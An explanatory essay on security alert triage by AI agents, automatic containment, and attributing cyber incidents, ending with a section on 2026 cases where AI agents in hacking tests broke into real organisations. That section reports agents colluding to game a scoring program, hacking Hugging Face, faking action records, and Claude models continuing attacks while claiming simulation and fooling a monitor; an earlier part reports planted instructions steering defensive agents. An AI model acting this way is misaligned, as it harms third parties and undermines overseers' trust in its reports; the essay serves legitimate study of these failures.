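Attacks can also look ordinary. A thief who logs in with a real password and reads a few documents may do only what the owner would have done. Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually train a self-learning detector to classify hostile activity as normal.

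### Fourteen million alerts at one centre

Security staff often complain about false positives, a term that covers several different things. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the quality of their tools' alarms. The practitioners attributed most false positives to benign triggers, which are correct alerts about events with a legitimate explanation. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents for sorting alerts, cites the 99% in the earlier paper's title as an empirical rate, although that study gathered opinions and did not count alerts.

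*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, breaks down the network alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois from December 2020 to July 2022. The centre had more than 17,000 users and nine security staff.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
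| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and one break-in set off 1,101 of them. If that break-in had set off few or no alerts, successful attacks would have caused about one alert in a million instead of one in 13,000. The share of alerts that come from attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

Common causes were just as important among the harmless alerts. Security testers working with the centre set off 2.7 million, mostly by probing for one widely publicised software flaw. Logging failures produced another 2.55 million, more than one alert in six. These failures were faults, but the centre generated alerts about them for information and did not treat them as signs of an attack.

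The line between failed attempts and benign triggers is less certain than it appears in the table. Yang and colleagues counted an alert as an attempt if the centre's automatic blocking system had acted on it and they knew of no innocent explanation. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security staff had set up to test the blocking system.

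About 39% of the alerts that led the system to block an address had benign triggers. Blocking an outside address for a while usually does little harm, so this error rate may be acceptable, though it would not be if the system were disabling employees' accounts.

Even after automatic blocking, nearly 14,000 alerts a day remained. All nine staff, working eight hours a day on nothing else, would have had less than 20 seconds for each. The network sensors also missed some real attacks. Users or other outside sources revealed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Seven of the 11 began with an existing user's account. Misuse of such an account is hard to recognise on a research network because legitimate users log in from all over the world.

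These figures come from one unusually open network and exclude alerts from software on individual machines. Still, the researchers could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts, even with the logs, plenty of time and help from the centre's own analysts. An analyst or program that must label every alert hostile or harmless will often have to guess.

### AI agents that sort alerts

Some centres now give the first sorting of alerts to language-model agents, which read each alert, search the logs and give a verdict. Published results vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent around GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and the best missed 40% of the attack alerts. The researchers'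 own system, AIDA, missed 3%.

| Test | Agent | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, first set | GPT-5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, second set | GPT-5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 30 |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, best standard method | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
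| | GPT-4.1 with AIDA | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |

One reason for the gap is that *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* supplied a file of relevant network traffic with each alert. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested received only the alert and had to find the evidence in four days of logs. The high scores are also uncertain because the samples were small. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 50 harmless alerts in the first set, but a model with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% would do the same one time in 20.

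The standard agents were wrong most often when a search found nothing. One method, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found something. A search for the wrong name or the wrong hour finds nothing whether or not there is an attack, so an empty result can be poor evidence either way, as a dead telephone line was in 1961.

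Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. One review method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132.

AIDA divides the work among three agents. The first investigates and commits to a verdict, the second looks for flaws in that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides. Dismissing an alert requires positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search. In one case, the first agent was 95% confident that seven logins to a mail account within three minutes were an attack. The second agent pointed out that none of the logins had failed and that all came from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The third agent correctly closed the alert.

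*CORTEX* also reports fewer false positives from cooperating agents than from a single one. But when Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA's investigator alone on 300 alerts, it caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the other agents cut false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore probably came from the investigator's instructions, including the rule to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence. The researchers had refined AIDA's instructions on other alerts from the same simulated network, which may have given it an advantage.

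The test was easier than the standard agents' results suggested. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated those two kinds of alert and dismissed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, fewer of each than AIDA. Nobody could have known in advance that this filter would work, but its success means that the test contains few cases where attacks and harmless events produce similar alerts. The other five attack alerts came from something other than website probing, and AIDA missed four of them.

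The proportion of attacks also affects how many escalations are correct. In this test, 18% of the alerts were attacks, which is realistic if failed probes count. If an agent with AIDA's error rates were looking only for successful break-ins, and these caused one alert in 10,000, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be correct.

The agents could not answer "cannot tell". In three of AIDA's seven misses, the alert's log entry differed from one labelled harmless only in the time and a process number, so the entry alone could not justify either verdict. AIDA's third agent could ask for another round of searching before deciding, but with GPT-4.1 it never did.

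Agents that can act on security alerts need more restraint than agents that only sort them. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models 40 simulated incidents each and let them isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Every incident contained a real attack, which the models correctly identified whenever they acted. But GPT-5.2 also took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious of the four, did so in 45%. Each model took about half or more of its actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target.

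Barnes also planted instructions in the emails and logs that the agents had to read. The more plausible ones influenced the agents' actions in 15–25% of incidents, so an attacker may be able to choose what the defender shuts down.

OpenSec's scoring rewards some of the behaviour that Barnes criticises. In the final report, each correct detail about the attack earns a point and each "unknown" loses half a point, which encourages guessing. The score also caps the total penalty for wrong actions, so GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite taking wrong actions in many more incidents.

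None of these tests measures whether an agent can tell a fault from an attack. The harmless alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test were mostly successful logins and routine network traffic, with nothing broken, and OpenSec has no incident in which the right response is to repair something without blaming anyone. The tests therefore give little idea of how an agent would handle the misdirected backup.

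### Cutting off machines and accounts automatically

Microsoft Defender, a widely sold security product, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft's documentation, it combines signals from email, accounts, devices and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker seems to control and cuts them off. It can disable an account, make other protected devices refuse connections from a suspect device, or isolate a device from almost everything except the security services needed to repair it.

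Microsoft requires 99% confidence for these actions, meaning a precision of 99%, so at least 99 in 100 actions should be against real attacks. Because this is an average, acting on 95 machines that are certain to be under attack and five that have only an 80% chance of it would still give 99% precision. Precision also doesn't count attacks the system misses. Microsoft calculates it from real customer data, using its own software and experts to decide which actions were correct, and gives no independently measured figure.

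If one alert in 10,000 indicates a real attack, then to be 99% sure of an attack, a system needs evidence that is almost a million times more likely during an attack than otherwise. No ordinary alert is that strong, so the system has to combine several, and a single fault that triggers them all can mislead it. Microsoft tests new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually, which should expose many shared faults before they do much damage.

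Customers can undo every automatic action. Isolation also ends by itself after a time, and staff can re-enable accounts from a central page, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains. Customers may exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses, though Microsoft advises against it. Expel, a security company whose service can disable customers' Microsoft accounts, exempts administrators. This reduces the risk of locking out the people needed to fix a mistake, but it also means the service will not disable the most powerful accounts if an attacker steals them.

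Microsoft's description of attack disruption reports no wrongful containments, but a related Microsoft system raised false alerts in April 2025. Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' login tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have recorded only information about the tokens. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords or other credentials might have leaked, according to a company statement quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). The site's author found his account blocked and had to change his password to get back in.

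In the Microsoft Entra ID lockouts, a single repair to a logging fault was mistaken for a wave of stolen credentials at many organisations. Two clues suggested a false alarm. The alerts also affected people who signed in without passwords, as Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* points out. A new Microsoft component had also appeared in customers' systems just before the accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the sign-in tokens involved.

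Google made a similar mistake in August 2026, when a bug led its automated systems to label hundreds of Blogger sites as malicious, according to TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive*.

### Two minutes or three hours

The best argument for letting software act alone is that attackers can do damage before an analyst responds. At the Illinois centre in November 2021, an intruder found a database account with no password at 3:42 a.m. By 3:44 the intruder had downloaded files to the server and begun using it to scan other organisations' computers, which raised the first alert. By the time an analyst cut the server off at 7:11, it had tried more than 5,000 connections to guess passwords elsewhere. Isolating the server at the first alert would have prevented most of these attempts. If the alert had been a false alarm, isolation would have interrupted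 one server until somebody checked it.

Microsoft reports a faster response at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, and the first serious alert came within an hour. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after that alert, and the attack went no further. The 128 seconds don't include the time between the file being opened and the alert. Microsoft sells Defender and chose this example, and nobody can know what the attacker would otherwise have achieved.

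Disabling an account may not take full effect immediately. Expel warns that a user who is already logged in can keep using some services for up to 90 minutes. Disabling the account quickly helps less if an intruder can keep working while the real owner can't log in again.

There is a strong case for isolating a single office computer quickly. The escalation threshold worked out earlier for an hour's isolation was about 0.5%, so requiring a 99% probability of intrusion will leave many probable intruders connected. The 99% requirement would be sensible for a server on which a hospital depends, but overcautious for most laptops. A better rule would set the required probability separately for each machine and action.

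The harm also grows faster than the number of machines. A colleague can help one employee who loses access, but if everyone loses it, there may be nobody left who can log in to reverse the decision. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, warns that attackers could cause such a lockout by staging activity that a defensive system will classify as an attack with high confidence. CSO Online (2026) reports that under certain conditions an attacker could use Microsoft's new isolation feature to disable all of an organisation's user accounts.

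High precision offers little protection against this trick, because the system may correctly detect an attack and still do the damage the attacker wanted. Enriquez recommends limits that reflect how much power each account has, as well as limits on the system as a whole.

One such limit would let software cut off a few machines or accounts by itself but require a person's approval for more. It would have contained the damage from an error like Microsoft's in April 2025. It would also slow the defence against malicious software that spreads to hundreds of machines in minutes, so somebody would have to be available at any hour to approve further action. At the Illinois centre, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during the working day.

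## Deciding whether a state is behind a cyber incident

A security team can cut off a hacked server without knowing who hacked it. But a government that wants to accuse another state, punish it or strike back has to establish that the incident was deliberate and find out who carried it out, who they were working for and what they wanted.

An accusation against a state depends on several uncertain judgments, so it is less certain than any one of them. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that an incident was deliberate. If it was, they are 80% sure which group did it, and if they have the right group, they are 70% sure that a government gave the order. The chance that they are right on all three points is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. If they are then 60% sure that the government meant to do damage and not just to spy, the chance that the whole accusation is correct falls to about 30%.

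A single piece of evidence can settle several of these questions together. An intercepted order from a general would show that the incident was deliberate, and who did it and why. Files on a victim's computer rarely reveal that much. The security scholar Herbert Lin distinguishes finding the machine, finding the person who used it and finding the party ultimately responsible, and points out that the last also raises legal and political questions. For example, if a government tolerates hackers but gives them no orders, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to blame the government.

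### Teenagers in the Pentagon's computers

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified American military systems, in a case that investigators called Solar Sunrise. The United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors. Part of the intruders' trail ran through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive show why officials suspected an Iraqi attack. The intruders had reached logistics and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its forces. The FBI memo *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998) records the Defense Department's concern about the scale and timing of the intrusions.

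Investigators traced the activity to a house in Cloverdale, California. On 25 February agents searched the homes of two teenagers, who confessed in front of their parents, according to an FBI memorandum from that March. An older teenager in Israel had been guiding them.

The Emirnet connection was evidence of Iraqi involvement, but officials could easily overrate it. Suppose they initially gave Iraq a 5% chance of being behind such a campaign, and that Iraqi hackers would have used Emirnet half the time and other hackers one time in 20. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the probability that Iraq was responsible rises to about 34%. But this trail also ran through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. The more countries hackers pass through, the more likely it is that one will look suspicious, as Russia did in the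 login records of the Illinois water district.

The method of attack did little to show whether a state was responsible. The intruders used a flaw that people had been exploiting for about a year and that many military administrators had failed to fix. A teenager could have exploited it, and a state would have had no reason to use anything better.

John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were "probably hackers", but that the overseas connection left them unsure (DVIDS, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). They could act without blaming Iraq. Investigators obtained nine court orders to follow the trail. Meanwhile, they kept the intruders out of new systems and steered them towards ones they had already entered, where they could download only worthless files. This limited the harm from waiting for the investigation, which took about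 three weeks.

### Olympic Destroyer and the planted evidence

Unlike the Californian teenagers, who had not tried to frame Iraq, the people who attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018 laid a false trail. Shortly before the opening ceremony, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disabled computers, the Wi-Fi and the website where visitors printed their tickets. It also stopped the ski lifts at one resort. The malware wiped files and stole passwords, so this was clearly an attack rather than a fault, and investigators went straight to asking who had written it.

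The clues suggested different culprits. Cisco Talos, the research arm of an American network company, examined them and concluded that investigators could not identify the culprit from the software alone.

| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| It wiped only the start of large files and looked for a file with a familiar name | Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea | Researchers had already published both details, so anyone could copy them |
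| It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3, a Chinese group | Both drew on Mimikatz, a tool that anyone can download |
| It contained a function for making encryption keys that researchers had seen only in one group's malware | APT10, another Chinese group | Another author could have copied or obtained it |
| It passed on stolen passwords in a similar way to NotPetya, the malware that spread worldwide in 2017, and contained unused pieces of a known exploit | NotPetya's authors | The exploit was public, and its unused pieces might have been bait |

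The most convincing clue came from software at the security company Kaspersky that compared Rich headers. A Rich header is a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add when they assemble a program, listing the tools that produced its parts. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that the header of Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component matched known Lazarus malware 100% and matched no other file in the company's collection.

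But the match didn't fit what the researchers knew about North Korea and Lazarus. Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, while this malware used the password "123". So some of the researchers checked the header against the program by hand.

The header listed parts made with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Microsoft released those tools, and it began with instructions that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. It also found a later version of the component whose header matched its contents, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the hotels began. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay from this version and, probably in their hurry,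 had forgotten to forge the header again.

The comparison software correctly found a 100% match between the two headers, but that did not mean there was a 100% chance that the same people had written both programs. If the header would appear by chance in only one unrelated program in a million, a match would seem to have a likelihood ratio of up to a million. But attackers have more reason to forge a fingerprint that analysts trust more, and if one attacker in 100 would copy this header to frame Lazarus, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however distinctive the header is.

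The forgery was exposed because the attackers had changed the label but not the code underneath it. An automated system could also compare the label with the code, and should do so before it reports a match. It would still have trouble detecting a more patient forger who built the program with the old tools.

### Who was responsible

Kaspersky did not name a culprit. As a Russian company, it might have been reluctant to blame Russia. That possible reluctance matters little to the finding that the header was forged, because anyone with the two files can repeat the check.

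In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused two of them of writing parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) notes that Russia's athletes could not compete under their own flag because of a state doping programme. This gave Russia a motive for revenge. Prosecutors called the clues pointing to North Korea a failed "false flag", an attempt to make someone else look responsible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* (2020). No court has tried the officers, so the charges remain accusations.

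If the charges are right, the resemblance to NotPetya pointed to the real authors. Researchers still had good reason to discount it, since someone borrowing public code would have left the same evidence. The Washington Post had also blamed Russian military spies within weeks of the attack, citing two anonymous American officials. Kaspersky dismissed such reports as rumours that nobody could verify, but the Post's report agrees with the later charges. The precise technical match was planted to mislead investigators.

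Olympic Destroyer's false flag may be unusual. Kevin Mandia, head of the security company Mandiant, argued that states avoid false flags because they do not want others to use them, according to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. If he is right, most technical matches are better evidence than the one in Olympic Destroyer. But analysts can count only the false flags they detect, so nobody knows how many have succeeded.

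### Three levels of work

Governments can identify culprits that security companies cannot because they have other sources of information. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels:

- Technical work establishes how the intruders got in and what their software did.
- Operational work combines those findings with other information to describe the whole campaign and the kind of attacker capable of it.
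- Strategic work asks who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. Computer files can show how an intruder entered, but they seldom reveal a motive. Findings at each level also inform the others, as when doubts about North Korea's motive led Kaspersky's researchers to re-examine the header.

Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into American government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with computer records, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also studied old aerial and satellite images of suspect buildings for signs of recently installed communications equipment. These sources, which together are far harder for a hacker to forge than a file header, let investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable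 certainty.

More sources do not remove analysts' own biases. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that local Shia activists attacked the national oil company, and who assume without enough evidence that Iran gave the orders. Attribution improves when analysts have more time, but in a crisis politicians may have to decide before the analysts finish.

Rid and Buchanan conclude that no technical routine can fully automate attribution. They wrote before language models could read code and search large collections of reports, so some of the work they describe is now easier to automate. Their main argument still holds, because analysing malware faster cannot reveal an order to attack if the code contains no trace of it.

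### How likely, and how good is the evidence?

Intelligence agencies report two kinds of uncertainty: likelihood, which is the probability that a statement is true, and confidence, which is how good the basis for that probability is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a well-tested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% may still be the best estimate, but the analyst should have little confidence in it.

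*ICD 203*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, attaches percentages to words. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior officials have found the combination confusing.

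The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) combines a confidence level with a probability. It assesses "with high confidence" that the GRU unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible for a list of attacks. It separately judges that the purpose of the Olympic attack was almost certainly sabotage, because the malware was designed to wipe data and disable computers. Judging the culprit and the purpose separately is good practice, since evidence for one may be of little use in judging the other.

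Organizations define "confidence" differently. American intelligence agencies base it mainly on the quality of their sources. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a list of attacks prepared for lawmakers, defines high confidence as belief beyond reasonable doubt with no viable alternative, which is close to a statement of likelihood. For high confidence, Sophos' *Confidence assessment* requires, among other things, that analysts have found little potential for deception. By that standard, the match between Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus did not deserve high confidence even before anyone exposed the forgery.

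An automated system should report both how likely it is that a group was responsible and how strong the evidence for that estimate is. Two systems might each give a 70% chance that a certain group was responsible, one after examining complete network records and the other after matching a single file header. One more check could reduce the second estimate to almost nothing, and an official deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know that.

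*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states had publicly given a likelihood or level of confidence in only a few instances. Sometimes governments do not mention an incident at all. In July 2026 a leaked memo tied cyberattacks on Minnesota water utilities to Iran, but an updated official advisory did not mention those attacks, according to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026). Officials may have doubted the link or wanted to protect their sources, and outsiders could not tell which.

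### Comparing explanations

Analysts who start with a favourite suspect will usually find evidence that fits. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. Analysts list every plausible explanation, then check how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help them choose, so they concentrate on the evidence against each explanation.

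The table applies the method to a fictional hospital whose computers have stopped working. The case is partly based on Olympic Destroyer, malware that added the passwords it stole to each new copy of itself. Kaspersky used the passwords in these copies to trace the malware's path, and found signs that it had reached a computer in Austria.

| Evidence | A state attacked the hospital | Criminals wanted money | Malware spread from a supplier by accident | A software update failed |
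|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware overwrote files beyond recovery | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Does not fit |
| Its code resembles a state group's | Fits | Possible | Fits | Does not fit |
| It carries passwords stolen from a supplier | Possible | Possible | Fits well | Does not fit |
| Nobody explored the hospital's network first | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits |

Accidental spread is the best explanation here. A program that considered only the resemblance in the code might name the right state but wrongly report that the state had deliberately attacked a hospital. The state would still be responsible for releasing the malware. NotPetya did this kind of harm on a large scale. An American hospital group lost important medical systems for about a week, and prosecutors describe the incident as part of a campaign that had also targeted Ukraine.

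The method works only if the correct explanation is on the list. In 1998 a list of hostile governments would have left out the two teenagers. Counting the clues can also mislead, because one forger may have planted several of them.

### Spying, preparing for sabotage, or making a mistake

Even when a defender correctly identifies an intruder, the intruder's purpose may be unclear. Ben Buchanan examined this problem in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A spy and a saboteur both begin by stealing passwords, exploring the network and installing a way to return. States also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as learning what attacks a rival is planning. The rival sees only an intruder who could do damage later and may respond with intrusions of its own, so each side can make the other feel less safe while trying to protect itself.

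The choice of target says a little about an intruder's purpose. A power station's controllers hold fewer secrets than a foreign ministry's email, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing sabotage. But a spy might want to know how the power station works, and a state might prepare sabotage for a possible war without having decided to carry it out.

Damage alone does not show what an intruder intended. Rid and Buchanan point out that a small power cut after an intrusion could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or an accident by someone who was only exploring the network. In the last case, the intrusion was deliberate but the power cut was not. A defender can remove the intruder without knowing which explanation is right, but a government needs to know before it retaliates for the power cut.

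### Letting the machine strike back

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked US National Security Agency documents, described a secret programme called MonsterMind. He said it would watch internet traffic for signs of foreign attacks, block them and be able to counterattack without a human decision. The agency did not confirm this, and no published document shows that such a system ever counterattacked. Snowden objected that attackers can disguise their location. An attacker in China might route an attack through Russia, and the American system might then hit a Russian hospital.

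An automatic counter-attack on the Solar Sunrise intruders might have hit an American university or the internet provider in the Emirates, because the intruders passed through other people's computers, including some at universities. Olympic Destroyer's operators used a server in Argentina. Someone had bought it through a Bulgarian reseller and managed it through a Norwegian address belonging to a service that hides its users' locations. If four in five attacks come through hijacked machines, the same share of counter-attacks will hit another victim, even if the system never mistakes a fault for an attack.

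As with isolating a hacked server, the main argument for automation is speed. A military briefing on Solar Sunrise warned that national decision-making was too slow for cyberattacks. A counter-attack could also aim only to disable the machine sending the malicious traffic, rather than to punish anyone, and that machine does as much harm whether the attacker owns it or has hijacked it.

A defender can usually stop an attack almost as quickly by blocking the traffic at the edge of its own network as by striking back. If a flood of traffic has already filled the connection, internet providers further back can block it. Neither response requires breaking into someone else's computer, which might also hold a hospital's records. Punishment can wait for better evidence, because striking back does not undo damage already done. Automatic retaliation would also let an attacker provoke a conflict between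 two countries by routing an attack on one through the other.

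## Intrusions by AI agents that no person ordered

The people who wrote Olympic Destroyer hid their identities, but somebody had clearly meant to disrupt the Games. In 2026 several AI companies found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody at those companies had wanted them to.

Such a break-in differs from an ordinary fault because the agents picked targets, looked for weaknesses and tried another method when one failed. It also differs from an ordinary attack, which requires someone who deliberately tries to get in, because the operator (the person or company running the agents) had no such aim. To the victim, it can still look exactly like an attack.

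### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the machines that process uploads, then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a language model sorting security alerts helped connect the warning signs. Staff removed the intruder, replaced the credentials and told the police.

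The company had records of more than 17,000 actions and correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but it mistook that system for an attacker's tool. It considered whether the underlying model came from a commercial service whose safeguards someone had bypassed or was a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. In fact, OpenAI was running its own models, with some safeguards switched off for a test.

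This was a reasonable mistake. The intruder stole credentials and hid its commands in public datasets, as a criminal might, and few defenders would have considered an escaped test. Assuming hostile intent may also have affected smaller judgments. Hugging Face wrote about separating real damage from "decoy activity", but hundreds of agents repeating each other's work could leave a similar trail without trying to mislead anyone.

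When the investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's commands, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead used a downloadable model on its own machines.

### Two investigations of the same break-in

The timetable draws mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
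|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the service that supplies them with software packages. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, and repair it |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet through a different flaw in the same service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems |
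| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents breaking into its own research systems |
| 20 July | The companies realise that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source |

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. The matching credentials alone were not conclusive, since the agents had found some credentials exposed on the internet, where other thieves could have found them. But Hugging Face's evidence also contained the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service, and an unrelated intruder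 would have been very unlikely to leave all of these traces.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The team did discover the activity behind the 19 July alert, but that was later activity that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made the connection to the break-in only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, a week after the intrusion ended. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

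### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. To prove success, an agent has to submit a secret string called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in the package service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

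METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, though both companies had at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags themselves, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. They hoped Hugging Face's files would reveal how it did so. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the flags they had generated.

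The agents had a narrow goal, but they attacked Hugging Face deliberately. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. The faked records METR found were small experiments, part of an effort to fool the scoring program rather than people.

METR's account of the motive is the best available, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates that the inquiry could cover and could remove confidential details. METR's researchers had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. One piece of evidence from the victim fits METR's account. According to Hugging Face's later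 timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

### Claude and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, all built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

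| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and took data | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
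| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, on the grounds that Claude believed the real systems it attacked were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, because it rested too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

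The later study restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model, shown the same results without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked far less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

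These experiments are better evidence than the models' explanations. They suggest that Opus 4.7 was partly mistaken about permission, while Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model kept attacking in most reruns, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring.

Mythos 5's transcript might mislead a defender who obtained it, as it first misled Anthropic. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true.

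When Anthropic first reached two of the affected organisations in late July, neither had noticed the intrusion. In the terms used for ordinary attacks, these were missed attacks, though nobody had ordered them.

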